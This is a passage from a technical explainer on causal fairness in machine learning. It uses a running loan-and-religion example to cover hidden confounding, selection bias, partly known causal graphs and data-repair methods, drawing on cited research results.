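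Rank preservation for a single continuous feature does not have even this consequence, because any two continuous distributions can be matched by rank. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore defend the assumption on other grounds. Matching by rank makes the smallest total change to the data, makes no change when the groups are identical and keeps people in their original order. It also avoids moving very successful people down the ranking, which would be hard to justify. These are reasons to prefer one matching over another, but not evidence that people would really keep their ranks.

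Their remaining reason is that many of the genetic, parental and social factors behind a person's rank would have been the same if the person had been born a different sex. This supports rank preservation only if these factors also have similar effects in both groups. For instance, assertiveness might be equally common among men and women but raise men's salaries and lower women's.

The same distinction applies to the lender. If a religion delays everyone's first loan by about two years, its members' ranks by years of borrowing would stay roughly the same. If instead devout members never borrow and other members ignore the teaching against borrowing, ranks within that religion depend mostly on devoutness, which may have little effect on ranks in the other religion.

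Recorded traits that religion does not affect can provide some evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Suppose the lender records parents' income, and its correlation with years of borrowing is r₀ in religion 0 and r₁ in religion 1. If religion is as good as random in this region, the correlation between X(0) and X(1) must lie within

r₀r₁ ± √((1 − r₀²)(1 − r₁²))

If both correlations are 0.9, then ρ is between 0.62 and 1. If they are 0.9 and 0, then ρ is at most 0.44, so people cannot all keep their ranks on a normally distributed score. Weaker predictors narrow the range of ρ much less. If both correlations are 0.5, ρ can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

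## What goes wrong when causes are hidden or the sample is selected?

A lender that never recorded place of origin cannot compare people from the same place who have different religions. It therefore has to correct for religion's effect on borrowing without knowing how much of the gap between religious groups religion caused. Even a lender with complete records of its applicants has no data on people who never applied, and their absence can also distort the comparison.

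### A gap the lender cannot divide

In the running example, religion causes 1 year of the 2.2-year gap in borrowing between the religions, but without Z the lender sees only the total gap. If it subtracts cA from years of borrowing, changing someone's religion from 0 to 1 changes the result by 1 − c. That effect is 1 if the lender subtracts nothing and −1.2 if it subtracts the whole gap. The lender can't tell from the group averages which value of c to use.

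The lender can still work out how large the error might be if it assumes a limit on hidden confounding, the association that hidden common causes create. In this method, called sensitivity analysis, the analyst picks a limit, finds the worst effect that could remain, and repeats this for other limits. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

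Suppose a hidden trait changes borrowing by β years, and the share of people with the trait differs by δ between the religions. Religion's effect is then 2.2 − βδ years. If the lender is confident that β is between −2 and 2 and δ is between −0.6 and 0.6, the effect is between 1 and 3.4 years. The midpoint of that range is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2A leaves an effect of at most 1.2 years in either direction. If the lender also knows that the hidden trait widens the gap, the effect is between 1 and 2.2 years, and subtracting 1.6A leaves at most 0.6 years in either direction.

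For religion to have no effect, βδ would have to be 2.2, so with δ = 0.6 the trait would have to add almost 3.7 years of borrowing. Nobody can tell from the lender's records whether that is plausible, but someone who knows the regions can judge.

### Hidden causes shared by two features

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this reasoning to counterfactual fairness. Their first example is the law school data, where race A affects earlier grades X₁ and the admission test X₂, and grades also affect the test. The working model assumes that the background terms of X₁ and X₂ are independent. A second model lets them have a correlation p, which stands for a hidden common cause. The procedure has four steps:

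1. Fit the working model and train a score on its residuals. If the working model is right, this score is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit the second model with p fixed, and use it to compute each student's grades and test result under another race.
3. Apply the original scoring formula to these counterfactual records.
4. Average the squared difference between the actual and counterfactual scores.

The analyst then repeats this for every p up to a chosen limit. With three or more features, each pair has its own correlation and some combinations of correlations are impossible, so the method searches for the worst combination among those that are possible.

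On the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as p moved away from zero, stayed roughly level from 0.1 to 0.9, and rose again near 1. A 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, with race as the attribute and health as the outcome, gave a similar curve. On both datasets, the residual score had lower measured unfairness than two ordinary regressions, one with race and one without. These results are not directly comparable, because for the regressions the researchers measured how far the predictions were from those of the residual score, instead of changing anyone's race.

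Some algebra suggests that hidden causes of this kind shouldn't matter much anyway. Suppose

X₁ = −A + U₁

X₂ = −A + X₁ + U₂

and a hidden common cause makes U₂ equal to 0.5U₁ plus unrelated noise. Regressing X₂ on A and X₁ gives −0.5A + 1.5X₁, so both coefficients are wrong. Now change A from 0 to 1. X₁ falls by 1 and X₂ falls by 2, while the regression's prediction falls by 0.5 + 1.5, which is also 2. The residual does not change, so a score based on it is still fair.

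The same thing happens whenever the background terms are additive and jointly independent of A, and the regression is flexible enough to fit the data. The unfairness in the experiments therefore probably comes from imperfect fitting. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slight misspecification causes the initial rise and that numerical instability causes the final one.

None of this helps the lender, because the method allows correlations only among the features' background terms, and the hidden cause in the lender's case affects religion as well as borrowing.

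### Hidden causes of the attribute itself

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes that also affect A, but limit the confounding with a number Γ ≥ 1. For an attribute with two values, knowing a person's hidden traits may change the odds that A = 1 by at most a factor of Γ. In the lender's example, the odds of belonging to religion 1 are 1 to 1 overall but 4 to 1 in the region with banks, so Γ must be at least 4 when region is hidden.

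In the coin example, X is 1 for 80% of people with A = 1 and 20% of people with A = 0, the groups are equally large, and the score is R = X. Suppose A came before X. To find P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)), the lender needs to know how many people with A = 0 would have had X = 1 if their A had been 1.

With Γ = 2, any hidden trait is at most twice as common in one group as in the other. Among people with A = 1, 20% have X = 0. Among people with A = 0, then, between 10% and 40% would have had X = 0 under A = 1, and the other 60% to 90% would have had X = 1. Averaging this with the 80% in the first group gives a probability between 0.70 and 0.85. The same reasoning for do(A = 0) gives 0.15 to 0.30. Other limits give these ranges for the effect of changing A from 0 to 1:

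| Γ | Effect on the chance that R = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| No limit | −0.2 to 0.8 |

The range reaches zero at Γ = 4 because a hidden trait that determines X and also affects A could then produce the whole association.

Schröder and colleagues derive bounds like these for three quantities: the direct effect of A on the prediction, the indirect effect through mediators, and the spurious effect, which is the association due to causes A shares with other variables. They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case value of each quantity below a limit the user sets. The modeller knows how the network computes its prediction, so only the mediators' response to A needs bounding.

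In 2023, researchers compared three versions of the network on simulated data with a hidden cause. The table shows the average bounds over five runs.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

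Training that ignored the hidden cause removed most of the indirect effect but left much of the direct one. However, the direct-effect bounds in the second row varied by about 0.05 between runs, so five runs are too few to estimate the advantage precisely. The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The accuracy-only network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects are unknown in real data, so these results can't be checked against them. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and choosing Γ requires knowledge from outside the data.

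### Ranges without a chosen limit

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does not need a limit like Γ. When all recorded variables are discrete, hidden variables with a limited number of values can reproduce any distribution of the records together with any possible value of the effect. In a model with four two-valued variables, for example, 17 values per hidden variable are enough. The method repeatedly draws hidden distributions and causal rules that fit the records, computes the effect for each draw, and reports the interval containing 95% of the results.

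In the COMPAS reoffending data, the share of defendants who received a high score was 25 percentage points higher among African-Americans than among others. The method attributed the whole gap to hidden common causes, with an interval of 23 to 28 points. But it found no effect of race because the causal graph contained no path from race to the score. The researchers produced that graph with an algorithm and their background knowledge, and if it is wrong, the interval is wrong too.

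For sex, the observed gap was only 6 points, but the indirect effect was between −2 and 17 points and the spurious effect between −13 and 15. Every model that fits the data remains possible, so the 95% interval partly depends on the weights the method gives those models before using the data. The range from the smallest to the largest draw is wider and approximates the worst case.

Wide ranges are less of a problem for someone trying to show that an effect exists. In one case that *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) classifies as non-compliant, the lower confidence limit is about 0.21 even under the strongest confounding considered, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05. Clearing a system is much harder, because the whole range must lie within the threshold and the range widens as the assumed confounding increases.

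### A sample that creates dependence

Selection can make the attribute depend on background traits that have nothing to do with it in the population. Suppose everyone comes from one region, and religion is unrelated to family background. Half the members of each religion have parents who owned a business. Let U = 1 for these people and 0 for everyone else, and let years of borrowing be

X = A + 2U + noise

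In the whole population, the gap between the religions is 1 year, which is religion's effect. But the lender has records only of people who applied for a loan, and religion 0 discourages loans, especially among people without a family business:

| | Religion 1 | Religion 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Business families who apply | 80% | 60% |
| Other families who apply | 60% | 10% |
| Applicants from business families | 57% | 86% |
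| Applicants' average X | 2.14 | 1.71 |

Among applicants, the gap is only 0.43 years. The members of religion 0 who apply despite its teaching mostly come from business families, which hides more than half of religion's effect. A lender that subtracted 0.43A would leave 0.57 years of that effect in the score.

On the graph, S is a collider because arrows from A and U both point to it. Looking only at people with S = 1 opens the path A → S ← U. If the lender has recorded U, it can recover the correct gap of 1 by comparing applicants with the same family background. This fails if the decision to apply also depends on years of borrowing, because the applicants then have unrepresentative values of X even among people with the same U.

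### When a standard model survives selection

Fawkes and colleagues worked out when selection is harmless. They assume that sex at birth is ignorable in a country's whole population, then ask whether any model in the standard class can have the right counterfactuals for the selected people. In this class, models fit the selected data, background terms are independent, and A shares no causes with other variables, so X(a) is independent of A.

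Such a model can be right only if the true X(a) is independent of A among people with S = 1, a condition called ignorability under selection. The condition is also sufficient, because a modeller could use the true values of X(a) as the background terms.

Ignorability under selection holds exactly when, for all a, a′ and x,

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

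where S(a′) is 1 if the person would have been in the dataset under a′. The derivation goes like this:

1. Ignorability under selection says that P(X(a) = x | A = a, S = 1) equals P(X(a) = x | A = a′, S = 1).
2. Bayes' rule turns each side into P(S = 1 | X(a) = x, A) × P(X(a) = x | A) / P(S = 1 | A), with A set to a on the left and a′ on the right.
3. Ignorability in the whole population makes P(X(a) = x | A) the same on both sides, so it cancels.
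4. The right-hand side now concerns people with a′ who would have had features x under a. Ignorability in the population means that people who actually have a and x would have entered the dataset at the same rate under a′, so they can stand in for them.

For selection to do no harm, changing the attribute must multiply everyone's chance of selection by the same factor, whatever their features. In the lender's example, moving from religion 1 to religion 0 multiplies the chance of applying by three quarters for business families and by one sixth for others. If it halved the chance for both groups, 57% of applicants in each religion would come from business families, and selection would do no harm.

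### A test that the Adult dataset fails

The condition has a consequence that an analyst can sometimes check. No probability exceeds 1, so the chance of selection for people with A = a and any features x can be at most

P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′) = [P(A = a | S = 1) P(A = a′)] / [P(A = a′ | S = 1) P(A = a)]

The right-hand side requires only each group's share of the dataset and of the population.

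The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from 1994 US census records, is 33% female, while the US population was 50.9% female that year. The threshold for women is therefore (0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509), or about 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in the census database who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year, so a woman who meets them is included with probability 1, which is above the threshold. Multiplying that probability by the ratio of men's overall inclusion rate to women's would give her a chance of about 210% had she been a man, which is impossible. Every model in the standard class therefore has the wrong counterfactuals for these data, however well it fits. Fawkes and colleagues point out that two earlier papers on path-specific fairness ran experiments on Adult that rely on this class.

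The thresholds are 0.42 for women in the German credit data and 0.79 in the law school data. Neither dataset has a known rule that guarantees inclusion, so the test cannot reject the standard models there, and it cannot support them either. Supporting them would require a census, a sample in which selection does not depend on both the attribute and the features, or an argument that selection satisfies the equal-factor condition exactly. This last case violates faithfulness. Law school applicants are neither a census nor a random sample, and grades and test results affect who applies.

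### Parity and nothing more

An analyst can fit a standard model anyway. In the lender's example, such a model treats the 0.43-year gap among applicants as the effect of religion and subtracts it. This equalises the average corrected value for both religions at 1.71, but changing someone's religion still changes their corrected value by 0.57 years.

As with any model that assumes ignorability, a score that is fair according to the model satisfies demographic parity among the applicants, but that is all we can conclude if the assumption is false. Silva reads this as another example of parity without counterfactual fairness, caused by a misspecified model.

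The truly fair value, X − A, averages 1.14 for applicants from religion 1 and 1.71 for those from religion 0, so it violates parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that truly fair scores all satisfy parity in the selected data only if ignorability under selection holds. Their example is a disability that halves the time a student can study each day. A student who reaches the law school applicant pool despite this disability is probably exceptional, and would have been without it, but a standard model compares her with the average applicant who has no disability.

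Someone could try to defend the standard model by reinterpreting its counterfactuals. The counterfactuals might describe people who would have applied regardless of their protected attribute, but nobody can identify those people. Or they might describe changing the attribute at the moment of application, but grades and test results are already fixed by then, so the analyst should change only the value in the attribute's column.

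### How much the missing people could matter

An analyst can apply sensitivity analysis to selection by assuming a limit on the share of the population missing from the sample. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, judged that 85% of the benchmark datasets that correspond to a real decision have selection bias. They computed the worst values that common fairness measures could take if the missing people were included.

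Demographic parity was the most robust criterion. Suppose a lender approves half of each religion in the data, the two groups are equally large, and 5% of people are missing. Even if the missing people are split equally between the religions, and the lender approved all of them in one religion and none in the other, the true gap in approval rates is only 5 percentage points. Equalized odds compares smaller groups, such as members of religion 0 who default. If these make up 4% of the population, the missing people could outnumber them. On the Adult dataset, with up to 5% of people missing and up to 5% of outcomes wrongly recorded, the worst-case violation of equalized odds reached its maximum.

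Additional assumptions can narrow the range or recover the effect exactly. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a population's average effect from a selected sample, such as a biobank whose volunteers are healthier and richer than average. These conditions restrict the form of the probabilities of treatment and selection. A lender would have to justify similar restrictions on how religion and other traits affect who applies.

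### Which group criterion a fair score satisfies

If selection can make a fair score violate demographic parity, it may satisfy some other criterion instead. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the answer depends on how the data came to be biased. They consider cases where A shares no causes with the features or the outcome, and where A and the true outcome are associated only because of the bias. Write N for the features that A does not affect. A counterfactually fair score in their setting uses only N, so the paths between N, A and Y determine which independences it satisfies:

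- *Measurement error.* A affects how an institution records the outcome but not the outcome itself. For example, police may record more of one group's crimes. The recorded outcome Y is a collider between A and the true outcome, so N and A are independent, and the score satisfies demographic parity.
- *Selection on the outcome.* A and Y both affect who is in the data. For example, sick people and richer people may both be more likely to have a laboratory test. Selection connects A to N through Y, and holding Y fixed closes the path, so the score satisfies equalized odds.
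- *Selection on the features.* A and N both affect who is in the data, as with the loan applicants. Selection connects A to Y through N, and holding N fixed closes the path. This leads to calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of Y = 1 in every group.

In the lender's example, a score equal to U violates parity among applicants, because 57% of one religion and 86% of the other have U = 1. If family background alone determines the chance of repayment, the score is calibrated, meaning that applicants with the same U repay at the same rate whatever their religion.

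Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute, adding each kind of bias in turn. The table shows the group differences for a counterfactually fair score. A difference of zero means that the score satisfies the criterion.

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
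| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Each score satisfied the predicted criterion almost exactly and violated the other two. The fair scores also compared better with ordinary predictors on unbiased data than on biased data. Under measurement error, the fair score was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Because the researchers built the attribute and the biases to match their assumptions, these results illustrate the theorem but cannot show how often real data meet its conditions.

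The paper claims an equivalence in each case, so a score that satisfies the right group criterion would also be counterfactually fair. This inference is much less secure than the reverse because it relies on faithfulness, which can fail when a lender deliberately adjusts a score to satisfy the criterion. The paper nonetheless proposes using existing tools for group criteria to make such adjustments. The calibration result also requires a score that keeps the relevant information in N. For example, a constant score is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated if repayment rates differ between the religions in the selected data.

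Satisfying a criterion among applicants does not guarantee it for everyone else. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) gives a condition under which calibration carries over to the full population. Selection must be unrelated to A among people with the same score, and also among people with the same score and outcome. A lender cannot rely on this if religion affects who applies. The lender also has repayment data only for the applicants it approved, so several kinds of selection may occur at once. In that case, there may be no single group criterion that corresponds to counterfactual fairness.

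## How much does a partly known causal graph help?

Suppose the lender's records include every common cause and cover the whole population. The lender may still not know which columns are causes of religion and which are effects. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn this from the independences in the data. They usually recover only some of the arrows, and the lender has to decide what to do about the rest.

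### From independences to arrows

Suppose all applicants come from one region. The lender has recorded their religion, distance from a bank, years of borrowing, credit limit and membership of a savings club that a congregation runs. Religion and distance affect borrowing, religion affects membership, and borrowing and membership affect the credit limit. The lender knows none of this. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, works in three steps:

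1. Link every pair of columns, then remove the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others. Borrowing and membership, for example, are independent among people of the same religion. Five of the ten links remain.
2. Look for v-structures. Distance and religion are both linked to borrowing but not to each other, and they are independent when the analyst does not hold borrowing fixed. Borrowing must therefore be a collider, which gives distance → borrowing ← religion. The same reasoning gives borrowing → limit ← membership.
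3. Orient any remaining link if one of its directions would create a cycle or a new v-structure.

The link between religion and membership still has no direction. The congregation might enrol its members in the club, or the club might draw people into the religion, and the graphs for these two cases imply the same independences. The result is the condensed graph that Verma and Pearl described, now usually called a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph).

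Background knowledge can orient more links. If the lender knows that people had their religion before they could join the club, it can draw religion → membership. One fact can also orient several links. Without the distance column, the data would not orient the link between religion and borrowing either. If the lender then learned that membership affects religion, it could also draw religion → borrowing, because the opposite arrow would create a v-structure that the data rule out. In 1995, Christopher Meek published four rules for deriving every such consequence.

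### Definite and possible descendants

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort features by whether they are descendants of A in the graphs that fit the independences and the background knowledge. A definite descendant is a descendant in every such graph, a definite non-descendant in none, and a possible descendant in only some. In the example, distance is a definite non-descendant of religion, borrowing and credit limit are definite descendants, and membership is a possible descendant.

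The critical set makes it possible to classify a feature X without listing every graph, which would take too long when there are many columns. It contains every variable that comes immediately after A on a path to X where the links could all point forwards and no two non-consecutive variables are linked.

- If the set is empty, X is a definite non-descendant.
- If the graph has an arrow from A to a member of the set, or if two members are not linked to each other, X is a definite descendant.
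- Otherwise, X is a possible descendant.

The case of two unlinked members is the least obvious. Without the distance column, the lender doesn't know the direction of religion's link to borrowing or to membership. Both features are only possible descendants of religion, but the credit limit is a definite descendant. If borrowing and membership both caused religion, they would form a v-structure at religion, which the lender would have detected in the data. Religion must therefore affect at least one of them, and through it the credit limit. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence*, proved the criterion for graphs learned without background knowledge. They used it to show that smoking causes breathlessness in a textbook network where the directions of smoking's own links are all unknown.

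The criterion does not help with the lender's original three columns. Causal discovery cannot orient any of the links between them, so place of origin and borrowing are both possible descendants of religion.

### Predicting from the unaffected features

In 2022, Zuo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing inputs on 100 random graphs, each with 10 variables, 20 arrows and 1,000 simulated records. Fair uses only variables that are definitely not descendants of the protected attribute, so its predictions are counterfactually fair if the graph is right. FairRelax adds the possible descendants, which improves accuracy but gives up the guarantee. The researchers measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

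| Inputs | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All features and A | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All features without A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| All true non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 |
| Fair | 0 | 1.137 |

Fair's error was 83% higher than that of the model that used every input. Most of this increase would remain even if the graph were fully known, since a model that used the true non-descendants of A had only slightly lower error than Fair. FairRelax had a lower error than both because it sometimes used features that A affected.

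These conditions are favourable because the researchers derived each partly directed graph from the true graph instead of learning it from the records, and computed the counterfactuals from the same linear equations that generated the data.

They also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. This time an algorithm learned the graph, with the added assumption that sex has no causes. In the learned graph, sex affected weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Leaving out these features along with sex reduced unfairness from 0.761 to 0 and raised the error only from 3.490 to 3.509. But the researchers generated the counterfactual grades with a model they assumed was correct, in which sex does not change any of the features that Fair uses. The zero unfairness therefore follows from the assumed graph and is not evidence that the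 graph is right.

### When the attribute has no causes

The student data contained no possible descendants, and Zuo and colleagues prove that this always happens when A has no causes. Every link at A is then an arrow pointing away from it, so any non-empty critical set contains an effect of A, which makes X a definite descendant. The lender can therefore find exactly the right features, as if it knew the whole graph.

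This result adds less than it seems to, because testing each feature for independence from A finds the same features without a graph. Both approaches assume faithfulness, but learning the graph requires many more tests, any of which can give a wrong answer.

Later experiments show how much those errors matter. In *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Fair on similar simulated data but learned each graph with the PC algorithm. With 10 variables, Fair's unfairness was 0.128, compared with 0.195 for a model that used every variable and 0.150 for one that left out only A. Their measure compares predictions under interventions on A, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2022. But Fair would have scored zero on this measure too if the graphs had been correct.

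### Classifying features from the attribute's neighbourhood

One way to reduce these errors is to learn less of the graph. Zheng, Liu and He (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge*, extend a test by Fang and colleagues that needs only the links around A. The algorithm finds A's known direct causes and its undirected neighbours, meaning the variables whose link to A has no known direction. It then classifies each feature X:

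1. If X is independent of A given the known direct causes, X is a definite non-descendant.
2. If X is dependent on A given the known direct causes and all the undirected neighbours, X is a definite descendant.
3. Otherwise, find every largest possible group of undirected neighbours that are all linked to one another. If X is dependent on A given the known direct causes and any one of these groups, whichever group the analyst chooses, X is a definite descendant. If not, it is a possible descendant.

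Each group in step 3 could be the rest of A's direct causes. If holding one of these groups fixed makes A and X independent, A does not affect X in at least one of the remaining graphs.

In the savings club example, religion has no known causes and one undirected neighbour, membership. Distance is independent of religion, so it passes step 1. Borrowing and credit limit depend on religion even among people with the same membership status, so step 2 classifies them as definite descendants. Membership remains a possible descendant.

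Step 1 closely resembles the test X ⊥ A | Z, except that the algorithm finds the list Z of A's causes, which the lender had to supply for that test. This is an advantage for an attribute such as religion, but a discovery error can put an effect of A on the list, and a feature that A affects may then pass.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared the local method with Fair on simulated data, using learned graphs. With 10 variables, the local method reduced unfairness from 0.058 to 0.012 but raised prediction error from 0.518 to 0.590. A model that used all the true non-descendants had an error of 0.513, so the local method was probably fairer partly because it dropped harmless features. With 40 variables, the two methods were about equally fair (0.025 and 0.026), and the local method still had a larger error.

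They also ran both algorithms on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, with marital status as the protected attribute. Neither algorithm found any possible descendants, but the two classified four features differently. For example, the local method classified the client's job as a definite descendant, while the other algorithm classified it as a definite non-descendant. "Definite" means only that the classification holds in every graph in the learned class, and the two algorithms had learned different classes.

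### Penalising the effect instead of dropping features

The lender may want to keep some features that religion affects. In 2024, Zuo and colleagues proposed training a model on all the features with a penalty for the gap between the distributions of R under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). To calculate the penalty, they estimate how each group of features depends on its known causes, simulate records under each intervention, and run the prediction model on them.

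They prove that a partly directed graph determines the two distributions exactly when no undirected link connects A, or an admissible feature, to any other feature. The lender doesn't need to know the directions of the remaining links. In their simulations, some penalty weights gave an error close to that of the unrestricted model and unfairness close to that of a model using only definite non-descendants. The benefit was clearest in a dataset of 32,581 borrowers with age as the protected attribute. Age affected every other feature in the graph, which left no unaffected features to use, but the penalty could still narrow the gap between predictions for ages 23 and 30.

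If an undirected link touches A, Zuo and colleagues suggest measuring unfairness under each orientation and penalising the average. This average can understate a large effect. In the coin example, the score R = X changes by 0.6 if A causes X and by 0 if X causes A, so the average is 0.3, which is wrong under both graphs.

Li and colleagues penalise the worst case instead. They show that the lender needs to consider only the possible sets of A's direct causes, not every graph. Without background knowledge, any group of A's undirected neighbours that are all linked to one another could be direct causes of A, in addition to the known ones. The method estimates A's effect on the prediction by adjusting for each candidate set. It then trains the model to predict accurately while keeping the largest estimated effect small.

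We can see how this works with the lender's original columns, where X = A + 2Z + noise. Suppose the lender considers scores of the form X − cA. All three columns are linked, so religion's direct causes could be any combination of the other two:

| Supposed direct causes of religion | Estimated effect of religion on the average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 − c |
| Place of origin | 1 − c |
| Borrowing, with or without place of origin | −c |

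Setting c = 1.1 minimizes the largest of these effects, which is then 1.1 years in either direction. The true effect is then only −0.1, because place of origin is the actual cause, but the lender cannot learn this from the data. If the lender knows that place of origin affects religion and that religion came before borrowing, only the middle row remains, and it can remove the average effect completely by setting c = 1.

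If the learned graph is right, the true set of causes is among the candidates, so the worst case across them is at least as large as the real effect. However, when Li and colleagues learned the graphs from simulated data, their method found only 27% of the correct adjustment sets, and 44% of the sets it proposed were correct. Supplying half of the true arrows as background knowledge raised these figures to 40% and 74%. With 10 variables and no background knowledge, their method improved on Fair mostly in accuracy, with an error of 0.623 compared with 0.747 and an unfairness of 0.119 compared with 0.128.

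### Bounds for people with particular features

Counterfactual fairness is harder to check on a partly directed graph because it concerns people with particular features. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask what predictions people with A = a and certain chosen features would have received if A had been a′. Their Proposition 1 states that the data determine the answer if no chosen feature is a definite or possible descendant of A. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower bounds that account for each set of chosen features that A might affect.

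The condition is not sufficient by itself. In the coin example with R = X and no chosen features, the condition holds automatically. But among people with A = 0, the chance that R would have been 1 under A = 1 is 0.8 if A causes X and 0.2 if X causes A, and the graph does not show which is true. The lender also needs to know the direction of every link at A, as in Zuo and colleagues' result for interventions.

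The training method starts with an ordinary classifier, then changes some of its decisions at random to keep the worst-case violation below a limit while making as few errors as possible. In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true effect for all four combinations of features that Su and colleagues report. The bounds were 0.25 to 0.30 wide, and three of the four included zero. On the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute, the method reduced unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. Using only definite non-descendants resulted in unfairness of 0.097 and accuracy of 70.4%.

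Nobody knows the true causal graph for the Adult dataset, so the researchers drew one at random from the class of graphs that the PC algorithm learned and treated it as the truth. Li and colleagues did the same with their real datasets. This tests whether a method works when some edge directions within the class are unknown, but not whether the class itself is right.

### Graphs over groups of columns

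Chikahara divides the columns into clusters and learns a graph over the clusters. This takes far fewer independence tests than learning a graph over the columns, and it does not require knowing the arrows inside a cluster. The method assumes no hidden common causes, no cycles between clusters, and faithfulness at the cluster level.

Arrows between clusters carry less information than arrows between variables. Suppose distance from a bank affects borrowing, attending a religious school affects club membership, and the lender puts borrowing and membership in one cluster. Distance and school then both have arrows into that cluster, as they would into a collider, but no single variable inside it receives both arrows, so holding the whole cluster fixed does not make distance and school dependent. The algorithm therefore records both the arrows and which independences hold around each cluster.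 It uses both to list candidate adjustment sets and splits clusters into single variables when it cannot find a valid set.

Training penalises the largest gap across the candidates, as in Li and colleagues' method. At least one candidate is valid if the assumptions hold and the learned cluster graph is right. In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters and linear equations, Chikahara's method had an average unfairness of 0.020, against 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' penalty and 0.052 for Li and colleagues' worst-case method. It also had the lowest error of the three, but its unfairness varied between datasets by more than these differences. The table compares the same methods on real data, listing the AUC, then the remaining gap between interventional distributions.

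| Data | Penalty with a graph over variables | Worst case over possible causes | Worst case over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.812, gap 0.015 | 0.764, gap 0.015 | 0.829, gap 0.014 |
| German | 0.756, gap 0.082 | 0.750, gap 0.151 | 0.760, gap 0.065 |
| OULAD | 0.641, gap 0.005 | 0.639, gap 0.003 | 0.660, gap 0.001 |

The standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim set out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), also groups columns, but an analyst does the grouping instead of an algorithm. The analyst sorts the columns into confounders and mediators and must judge whether any hidden variable affects more than one group. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* adds that the model still works if the protected attribute A affects the outcome only through other variables.

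For the lender's three columns, this sorting helps more than any discovery algorithm. The data cannot determine the direction of any link, but putting place of origin with the confounders and borrowing with the mediators is enough to identify the correct adjustment of 1 year, without assuming faithfulness. The sorting does not show which possible mediators are unaffected by religion, but the lender can look for them by testing each one for independence from religion given the confounders.

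Sorting columns by hand can put one in the wrong group. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives postcode as an example of a confounder, but a person's religion may affect where they live now, which would make postcode a mediator. Discovery can sometimes expose this mistake. If the lender has also recorded the result of a housing lottery that is unrelated to religion but affects where people live, the lottery and religion form a v-structure at postcode. The algorithm would then draw an arrow from religion to postcode, and the lender could correct the sorting.

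## What do methods that use no causal graph assume?

A lender that distrusts a learned causal graph can use a method that needs no graph. Some of these methods alter the training data, some generate the record each applicant would have had with a different religion, and others subtract religion's contribution from the features or the score. They still rely on causal assumptions, which are often harder to notice than a wrong arrow in a graph.

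### Repairing the training data

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) treats unfairness as an error in a database. The user sorts the features into admissible ones, K, through which A may influence the prediction, and inadmissible ones, I. The system then adds and deletes training records until A is related to the outcome only through K.

Its target is justifiable fairness, a stricter form of the interventional fairness that sets K as well as A. For every set of features F that contains K, and every value f,

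P(R = r | do(A = a), do(F = f)) = P(R = r | do(A = a′), do(F = f))

Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with two colleges, where department is the admissible feature:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College 1, first department | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| College 1, second department | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| College 2, first department | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| College 2, second department | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 |

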